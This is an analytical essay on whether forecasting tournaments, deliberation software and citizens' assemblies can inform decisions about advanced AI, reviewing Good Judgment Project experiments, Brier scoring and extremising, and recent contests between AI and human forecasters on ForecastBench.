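# Can forecasting tournaments, deliberation software and citizens' assemblies mature in time to inform decisions about advanced AI?

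## The tools, the decisions, and three tests of a tool

Collective epistemic tools are methods and systems that combine the judgments of many people, or of AI systems, so that a group knows more or decides on better grounds. *AI tools for collective epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes several, including notes that add context to misleading posts anywhere on the internet and public track records for people who make claims. Forecasting tournaments, deliberation software and citizens' assemblies already have records long enough to judge.

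Forecasting tournaments, deliberation software and citizens' assemblies all have advocates who want governments and AI companies to use them for decisions about advanced AI, but all three may not mature in time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review predictions of when AI will do most economically valuable work as well as people can. They concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the investments and preparations they discuss would not mature soon enough to be useful.

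### What goes in and what comes out

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people or AI systems give probabilities for stated events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Each question has a deadline and a rule for settling it, so entrants might be asked "Will a court suspend this law before 1 July?" rather than "Will this law run into trouble?" Entrants usually revise their probabilities as news arrives, and the organisers combine them into one figure. The review article *Forecasting Tournaments* describes how the Good Judgment Project won a very large geopolitical tournament. It trained its forecasters against common biases, had them work in teams and prediction markets, moved the best of them (the "superforecasters") into elite teams, and tuned the formulas that merged their answers. A tournament produces a probability for each event and, later, a record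 of which forecasters were accurate. AI forecasters, which are language models combined with search and other software, now compete on the same terms.

Deliberation software gathers short statements and votes from many people online and finds where they agree or divide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles for a model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans, and then refined a model on them. Much of this software relies on bridging, which ranks statements by the support they get from people who usually disagree. Suppose 1,000 voters fall into a group of 600 and a group of 400. A proposal to ban some use of AI wins 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, or 650 votes in all. A proposal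 to publish safety tests wins 62% and 60%, or 612 votes. A plain count puts the ban first, but a simple bridging rule that multiplies the two shares puts publication well ahead, by 0.37 to 0.19. The organisers end up with a map of opinion and a short list of statements that both groups can accept.

A citizens' assembly is slower and smaller. Organisers choose residents by lot so that the group mirrors the population, and the members hear evidence, argue and write recommendations. Political theorists call the random choice "sortition" and the resulting body a "mini-public" (Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI and Democratic Publics*). In a recent European panel on democratic resilience, about 150 people from all 27 EU member states met for three sessions over three months and gave a Commission vice-president 23 recommendations, with AI among the topics (European Commission, *Commission welcomes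 European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*).

### Accuracy, adoption, influence

People who praise these tools often confuse three kinds of success. Accuracy concerns the quality of the judgment. Adoption means that people who make or prepare decisions use the tool regularly. Influence means that the tool changed at least one decision.

A tool can do well on one test and fail the next, as when a good pilot is not adopted. Anthropic's exercise produced a model that was, in some areas, less biased than the standard one. But in January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Landemore concludes that the proof of concept exists but the will to use such methods is missing.

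Adoption without influence is harder to spot because it looks like success from outside. A minister might convene an assembly every year, thank its members, and each time do what the ministry had already planned. Heavy traffic on a website is even weaker evidence of influence. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam look at digital participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore, and warn that platforms can generate engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to the results. To establish influence, one has to know what the decision-maker would have done otherwise, and usually nobody has recorded that.

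A forecast can also be influential without being accurate. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of AI progress help shape that progress, because an optimistic forecast attracts money and talent and may speed up development, whether or not its author had good grounds for it. So the fact that officials acted on a forecast doesn't show that they should have.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the formula for a yes-or-no question as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question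 scores 0.25 on each.

Squaring the error gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports f. The expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. If p is 80%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.16, while an exaggerated report of 100% has an expected score of 0.20. If the score were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the forecaster would do better to exaggerate, because the honest report would average 0.32 and the exaggerated one 0.20.

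Published Brier scores are not always comparable, because some publications add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. A score also means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. If only one in ten of the listed events happens, a person who says 10% every time averages 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular event. ForecastBench, a standing contest between AI systems and people, therefore adjusts its scores for difficulty. Its leaderboard now shows a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Constant answers of 50% score 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%.

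Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, one groups their forecasts by stated probability and compares the probability for each group with the share of its events that happened.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. This forecaster has zero resolution, which is the degree to which outcomes in the different bins depart from the overall rate. *Brier score composition a mini tutorial* (2015) works through a set of seven forecasts. All three events in the "seventies" bin happened, as did two of the four in the "sixties" bin. The overall rate was five out of seven, which gives a resolution of 0.061.

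### When there is no answer key

No one will ever be able to mark the European panel's 23 recommendations right or wrong. A recommendation combines beliefs about what would happen with a judgment about what would be good, and only the beliefs can be checked against outcomes.

For an assembly or an online deliberation, accuracy has to mean how informed, representative and stable the resulting judgments are. Researchers can test whether members know more at the end than at the start. They can compare members with the population in attitudes as well as age and region, since people who agree to spend weekends on public policy may differ from those who decline. They can also ask members again months later, or give a second panel the same evidence and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. An assembly could pass all these checks and still recommend a policy that fails, because the experts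 who briefed it were wrong about the consequences. The checks are therefore a weaker standard than a Brier score, and passing them should not earn an assembly the same trust as a good forecasting record.

### Which decisions, and which tool for which part

The four kinds of AI decision at issue are releasing a model, delaying a training run, passing or postponing a law, and signing an agreement between states. Few people make these decisions. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials settle them in private meetings. Austin cites a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. How many bad things will happen and how bad they will be are questions of fact, but whether the benefits are worth them is a question of value, and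 Austin complains that nobody elected Altman to answer it.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a form of government based on this division, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Speculators would bet on how high it would be if a proposed policy passed and how high if it did not, and bets whose condition did not occur would be called off. A policy that the market clearly favoured would become law. The division can be useful even to people who don't want this system. The paired bets also provide conditional forecasts, meaning the probability of one event given that another happens.

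Older industries already separate the two kinds of question, with engineers estimating a risk and a regulator deciding how much is tolerable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite the British nuclear rules, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Forecasters who put a plant's risk at 1 in 100,000 can tell the regulator that it falls between these limits, but their skill doesn't help decide where the limits should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists what setting such limits for AI would require: weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how to treat uncertainty in all of these. AI companies mostly avoid the problem at present. Ziosi and colleagues find that the companies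 set thresholds for what a model can do, as a proxy for how much harm it is likely to cause.

Every one of the four decisions has both parts.

| Decision | Facts about the future | What people value |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | How likely serious misuse is under open or restricted access | How much risk to bystanders the benefits justify |
| Delaying a training run | Whether rivals would also wait, and whether the time would yield better safeguards | How to weigh later benefits against a lower chance of disaster |
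| Passing or postponing a law | Whether the law would prevent accidents, and at what cost | Which harms to prevent, and whose freedom to limit |
| Signing an agreement between states | Whether the other side would comply, and whether inspectors would catch cheating | How much national control to give up for shared restraint |

Forecasting tournaments can help with the middle column, most directly through conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because most are unconditional. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance does not know whether any available action would change that. Citizens' assemblies and deliberation software belong mainly to the right-hand column. An opinion poll is cheaper than either, and Austin cites one in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.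 But deliberation is supposed to have participants hear the possible downsides of a slowdown and defend their answer to someone who disagrees, which the poll did not require.

Some tasks fit none of the three families. If a model has just behaved dangerously and engineers need to know why, the question is about the present and calls for specialists. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies should not do this diagnosis because they are slow, lack the expertise, and could not safely be given some of the information. It proposes that they instead set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials kept within them.

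The division is less clean than it looks in the table. The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that values and beliefs separate so easily, and AI supplies good examples. Whoever writes the forecasting question "Will an AI accident kill more than 100 people?" has already decided to count deaths and not, say, a gradual loss of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues note that harms to fundamental rights are hard to express in the terms of risk management. And an assembly that weighs a delay against its drawbacks must rely on someone's estimate of those drawbacks. For most real decisions it would be useful to combine the tools, so that an assembly hears forecasts as part of its evidence and its priorities help determine what to forecast.

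### What "mature" means

A tool is mature for a given decision when people have tested it on the relevant kind of question, its answer is available within the decision window, and the decision-makers trust the tool. The decision window is the time between when a decision comes under consideration and when someone makes it.

A forecasting tool has to be tested on the kind of question it will be used to answer. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on whether a model will pass some benchmark by December but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general. Nobody can yet check the second kind of forecast against an outcome, which is partly why they call the infrastructure for AI forecasting "immature". Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that could eventually let a person type in a question about the future, as into a search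 engine, and get an estimate as good as a superforecaster's. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* explains why this may take longest to achieve for the most valuable questions, which tend to be hard. Answering one resembles a research project more than the few hours' work behind a typical public forecast.

Availability depends as much on how soon the decision must be made as on how fast the tool works. An annual survey of experts may be useful to a legislature that debates a bill for two years but useless to a company that must decide next week whether to release a model. Sarma and colleagues judge that annual assessments will be too slow in general if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s.

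Better engineering does less to secure trust than to meet the other conditions, and agreements between states require the most trust. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026), writing with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, argues that rival laboratories and rival governments will slow down together only if they have verification and a witness whom every party finds credible. Evaluators whom the laboratories engage, and who apply thresholds the laboratories wrote, cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. The essay proposes a global citizens' assembly as the witness. Washington or Beijing might not believe such a body even if its members deliberated well, and a forecasting team with an excellent Brier score would face the same difficulty if one side had hired it.

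## Randomised experiments on human forecasting

Much of the experimental evidence on how well people forecast comes from one tournament. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran it from 2011 to 2015 in four seasons of about nine months each. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions the agencies had chosen, on subjects from the price of oil to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA stopped funding the other groups after the second season, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

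In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and co-authors report that over the first two seasons their best method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the rival groups by 40%. The project also randomly assigned its own forecasters to different conditions within the tournament. These experiments make it possible to estimate how much some of the methods contributed, whereas the win alone would show only that they worked in combination.

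### Who took part, and what varied

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the tournament's first two seasons. It began with 2,246 volunteers, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a university degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who answered enough questions received $150 after the first season and $250 after the second, regardless of accuracy. The results therefore come from well-educated people who liked forecasting enough to do it for very little money.

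In the first season the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three training groups and one of four ways of working. One group got no training. Another got scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures and to use decision trees. The third got probability training, which taught them to look for a reference class (a set of similar past cases whose outcomes suggest a starting probability), to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Forecasters either worked alone, worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, worked in online teams of up to 25, or traded in a prediction market. The second season kept the probability training and dropped the arrangement in which people working alone could see others' forecasts.

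One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers averaged daily Brier scores, using the doubled version, which runs from 0 to 2, so a constant answer of 50% scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. Because people chose which questions to answer, the main analysis compared each forecaster with others on the same question, so nobody could look skilled by picking easy ones.

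### Training, teams and selection

About 45 minutes of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four seasons, by between 6% and 12%. In the last season, the project asked trained forecasters which lessons they had used, and those who cited comparison cases and base rates tended to do better. This correlation doesn't show that using those lessons improved accuracy, since people may have used comparison cases on the questions where good ones were easy to find.

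Teamwork improved accuracy by about another 10%. This was less obvious in advance, because the errors of independent forecasters partly cancel out, while team members can persuade each other of the same mistake. Mellers and colleagues found that teams were more accurate than people who could only see the crowd's forecasts, who were more accurate than people working alone. Team members shared news articles and their reasoning, and those who commented more were somewhat more accurate.

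Selection had a large effect, though the experimental evidence for it is weaker. After the first season, the project put the 60 best performers, five from each condition, into five elite teams. These superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin in the second season. If luck explained their first-season scores, they should have slipped back towards the average, but they held their lead for two years in a row, according to *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), by Mellers and co-authors.

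However, the project put all 60 in elite teams, so there was no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary ones. Their performance therefore reflects a mix of talent, able teammates, a flattering label and much more work. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and co-authors acknowledged the problem and said they planned experiments to test how the same people would have done without the label.

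Later evidence suggests that much of the advantage comes from the forecasters themselves. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Tetlock and others, covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts. Forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and people with higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds were more skilled. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, examines the tournament's fourth season, when some elite forecasters worked individually in a prediction market and others in team polls. Under both systems, small elite crowds were more accurate than ordinary crowds three times their size.

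Prediction markets and polls were close in accuracy. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In a poll, the usual tournament format, forecasters state probabilities directly. Tetlock told Penn Today, in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, that in theory markets should "always win" because they are the most efficient way to pool what a crowd knows. In the experiment behind *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers weighted and adjusted the forecasts statistically.

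Some of the markets' weakness came from their design. A conventional market needs enough traders on both sides of a bet, and few people may want to trade on an obscure question. Robin Hanson devised an alternative in which an automatic dealer always quotes a price. Atanasov and colleagues report a randomised comparison with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which the automatic dealer produced more accurate prices, especially where few people traded. Markets with this design were as accurate as polls. For an organisation setting up a forecasting system, whom it recruits probably matters more than whether it uses markets or polls.

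### Merging the forecasts

The project got more from arithmetic than from any single psychological intervention. Tetlock and co-authors credit their method of merging forecasts with a 35% improvement over plain averaging. (These percentages have different baselines, so they do not add up to the winning margin.)

The method starts from people's most recent forecasts and gives more weight to those with better records. It turns each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. It averages these, multiplies the average by some number a greater than 1, and converts the result back into a probability. The multiplication pushes the group's answer away from 50%, and forecasters call this step "extremising". In symbols, with weights w that sum to 1:

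L = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), and the final forecast is 1/(1 + e^(−aL)).

Suppose three people with equally good records forecast an event at probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Their log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.39, which average 1.03, or a probability of about 0.74. Doubling the average log-odds gives 2.05, or a probability of about 0.89, which is higher than any of the three forecasts.

Extremising makes sense when forecasters have different information. Suppose all three started at 50% and each then saw a different, independent piece of evidence. Someone who had seen all three pieces would add up the log-odds, which is the same as tripling their average, and would arrive at 0.96. If the three had instead all read the same newspaper article, there would be nothing to add and 0.74 would be right. Real groups fall somewhere in between. *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes, explains extremising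 as a simulation of what would happen if people shared their information.

The best choice of a therefore depends on how much the group's evidence overlaps, and a bad guess makes the forecast less accurate. If the evidence supports 0.96, moving the forecast from 0.74 to 0.89 cuts the expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.047, on the simpler scale from 0 to 1. If the evidence supports only 0.74, the same move raises the expected score from 0.194 to 0.217. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say that such algorithms generally have not made superforecasters significantly more accurate. One likely explanation is that superforecasters had already shared their information with their teammates.

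Extremising can also go wrong with rare events. Say an event happens in 5% of similar cases, and a group that has seen worrying evidence puts it at 20%. Everybody has moved up from the base rate, but the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, so doubling the log-odds lowers the forecast to about 6%. Anyone extremising forecasts of an AI disaster would have to correct for this, for instance by measuring the log-odds from the base rate, if there is one.

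The formula also doesn't help when everyone is wrong in the same direction. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues recall that the best forecasters started near 20% and drifted down. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted. Trained teams averaged a very poor score of 1.44 on the question, slightly worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Extremising these low forecasts would have increased the error.

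The project could tune its formula because it had hundreds of settled questions. Atanasov and colleagues used the first three seasons to set the parameters for the fourth. A group that forecasts events ten years away has no such record for estimating a.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The best-known claim about the tournament is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. It appeared in David Ignatius's November 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications.

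People later attributed the claim to a study by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran for their own staff on a classified network. Over 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.15 against the market's 0.23. The column cannot have been based on this result; according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column came out, and Ignatius may have seen figures from the previous season.

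More importantly, the study did not test superforecasters separately. The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", pooled the answers of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, then weighted and extremised them. Even specialists have got this wrong. Atanasov and colleagues still cited the study in 2024 as evidence that elite forecasters beat the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, whose company has an obvious interest in that claim, concede that nobody has data for a direct comparison.

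The fullest critique is *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (two forum usernames and a research consultancy). It attributes part of the gap to the different ways of combining forecasts. The analysts used a thinly traded market, while the project used a poll with a finely tuned algorithm. The project's own prediction market performed about as well as the analysts' market, while the project's plain average performed notably worse. Goldstein's team also picked the project's best method after seeing the results, although the team replied that several other methods came within 2%.

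These objections seem right, and they narrow the claim considerably. A commenter on the critique adds that an analyst who specialises in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble for fun, so the market may not have measured expertise. The remaining finding is that a crowd of outsiders without access to secrets, combined with a good algorithm, beat a small internal market whose members had that access. This can help an agency decide how to collect forecasts, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust outsiders over its own experts. The only study technicalities and colleagues found that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts is unpublished, and in it the forecasters led by about 3%.

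The internal market is also a doubtful proxy for ordinary intelligence work, which mostly consists of written reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Stastny and Lehner tried to compare the two. Because the reports rarely gave numbers, they asked five analysts to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.188 against 0.252 for the reports.

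Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before opening each report, and these scored 0.194, about as well as the whole market. Readers whose own forecasts were worse also extracted worse forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five, so the study may have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence agencies do not systematically score their own estimates, so there is no baseline for measuring how much anyone outperforms them.

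### Accuracy over longer horizons

Forecasts get worse as the event gets further away. For questions that stayed open at least a month, Mellers and colleagues give average Brier scores by when people made the forecast. These are the results for the second season, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
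| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone scored only slightly better than the 0.5 they could have got on yes-or-no questions by always answering 50%. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as untrained people did in the last, so their skill gained them weeks or months of warning. But the superforecasters' error was more than three times as high in the first week as in the last. The table combines questions that stayed open for very different lengths of time, so it cannot show how much accuracy falls with each extra month of lead time.

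Early forecasts were also too confident. When people said they were 100% certain during the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the final fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update.

Tetlock's earlier research supports the same conclusion. For a study published in 2005, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on topics such as the stability of states and the growth of emerging markets. *Forecasting Tournaments* reports that the experts had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those with a strong need for definite answers were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on longer-range questions in their own field. The experts took part anonymously and had no prize to win, so the study may understate what motivated forecasters can do. Still, it gives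 no reason to think that subject knowledge makes up for the difficulty of forecasting further ahead.

We can mostly only guess how far these results extend to questions several years away. In the first two seasons, the longest question stayed open for 418 days. We can't simply extend the decline in the table, because some slow processes, such as population growth, may remain fairly predictable for decades. Slow feedback is a more serious difficulty. To find its first superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project scored people on 85 questions that closed within a season. Finding people with a comparable record on ten-year questions would take at least ten years, and many decisions about advanced AI will be made sooner than that. Most organisers instead ask people who have done well on short questions, but the tournament did not test whether their skill carries over to longer ones.

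### From a better score to a better decision

The experiments are strong evidence that training and teamwork improve accuracy on precisely worded questions that settle within about a year, because the researchers assigned forecasters at random and the results held up over repeated seasons. They did not test whether people who received the forecasts made better decisions, and a better Brier score does not guarantee that.

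Suppose an official will order a costly precaution whenever the forecast chance of an attack exceeds 10%. If the attack happens, a method that raises the forecast from 74% to 89% improves the Brier score by about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the official would have acted anyway. If no attack happens, a method that lowers the forecast from 12% to 6% improves the score by only 0.011, yet it reverses the decision. An average score over a hundred questions does not show which improvements would change decisions.

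The tournament's sponsors did not treat its results as decisive either. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) reports that the agencies have struggled to build crowd forecasts into their regular analysis. Mandel has proposed a cleaner trial, in which the internal market and analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions, to establish which is more accurate. Finding out whether the forecasts change decisions would require giving them to randomly chosen officials, withholding them from others, and comparing what the two groups did.

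## Live contests between AI systems and human forecasters

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers searched for evidence, compared notes and revised their estimates over months. AI forecasters do a shorter version of the same work in minutes. During 2026, there was no longer a statistically significant difference between the best AI forecasters and top human forecasters in the two main live contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval.

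### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a "scaffold", a program that runs the model through a series of steps. Cassi, a company whose system ranks near the top of several contests, described its steps to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds for *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent pages and discards the irrelevant ones. Several models then forecast separately, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. If the question comes from a prediction market and the result is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

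The AI company xAI entered a much simpler system. It gave the company's Grok model the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. In early 2026 the two entries tied for second place on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters.

Both systems collect several forecasts because a language model's answer varies from one run to the next, and averaging removes some of that noise. Some developers also vary the instructions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes a system that asks for an outside view, an inside view and a contrarian view. The outside view normally starts from how often similar things happen, and the inside view from the details of the case. The system averages the three forecasts in log-odds, as the Good Judgment Project did with its forecasters' probabilities. It then generates a challenge to the average and, in a last step, weighs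 that challenge and produces the final probability.

Many developers then correct the output using past results. In the most common method, Platt scaling, they multiply the log-odds by one number and add another, choosing both to fit questions that have already resolved. Extremising is the special case in which the first number is above 1 and the second is zero. The forecasting platform Metaculus reports in *AI forecasting in 2026* that the correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Cassi skips the step because it finds current models already well calibrated.

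In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tested a system from the company FutureSearch and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and Alexander asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents, read 16 websites and begun researching whether people could install better air cleaning in their homes. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

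Its explanation described a series of steps that would all have to succeed. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine work have failed. The project planned to bring products to market in five to seven years or more, which left little time for trials, approval and mass use. People might not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. And because the United States does not routinely count colds, it would be hard to confirm that they had fallen by half even if they had.

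A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement suggests that the answer did not depend on one program's quirks. It does little to show that the forecasts are accurate, because all three may have relied on the same evidence, and nobody can score them until 2040.

AI forecasts are much cheaper than human ones. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. Metaculus found that the top 15 prizewinning bots in its autumn 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question. So even an AI that is only as accurate as good human forecasters would let officials ask hundreds of questions that they could not afford to put to people.

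### ForecastBench

Asking about events that have already happened is the quickest way to test a forecaster, but the forecaster may have access to the answers. Metaculus discusses a system that narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 settled questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The result was not repeated on other questions, and critics suspected that the system had retrieved some articles published after the events. Questions that are still open when the forecasters answer provide more convincing evidence.

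The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses only such questions. It issues a new set every two weeks, half "dataset" questions and half "market" questions. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated statistics. One example, from *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), is whether the Philippines will have more riots over the next 30 days than its recent average. Entrants forecast each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and have included whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

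The superforecasters and the newest AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the organisers adjust every Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the market's own score. Suppose the market puts an event at 60%, a forecaster says 70%, and it happens. The market scores 0.16 and the forecaster scores 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers fit a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty. The model can compare the superforecasters with recent systems because older AI models answered overlapping sets of questions.

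In the original 2024 comparison, superforecasters clearly beat every model. In October 2025 they still led, scoring 0.081 against the best model's 0.101 (lower is better), and Bastani and colleagues projected that models would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year. In July 2026, four months before the projected date, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

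The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The other systems had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a moderate gap in either direction. The human score on market questions is based on only 57 settled questions.

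Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no system had done before. On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions beat the superforecasters in preliminary results. This is less surprising, because a program can look up years of riot statistics in seconds. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways the better test, because they more often require judgment about one-off events.

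### A frozen baseline, and prices in plain sight

Good Judgment published a reply, *Not So Fast*, eight days later. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check.

It objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. This could bias the comparison either way. Superforecasters would probably do better today because they have AI tools that they lacked in 2024. But the adjustment measures both humans and AI systems against the market, and if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, it is now harder to beat them by the margin the superforecasters did.

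A more serious complaint is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each. The company's basic service uses at least 16 people per question and lets them revise their answers. Teamwork improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, so ForecastBench probably understates what a well-run human team can do.

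Good Judgment also accuses AI systems of copying market prices, which the organisers of ForecastBench show to entrants on its main leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues had already found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Markets are fairly accurate, so a system that copies them scores well without any forecasting skill.

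Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how good. Someone who simply handed in the price shown would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026, and about three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that. ForecastBench also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time, and with it they scored 68.1. They would have done better to copy it exactly. (These models had no access to news either, so the lower score understates what a full AI forecaster could do where no market exists.)

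Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few of the 527 entries would beat the market by luck.

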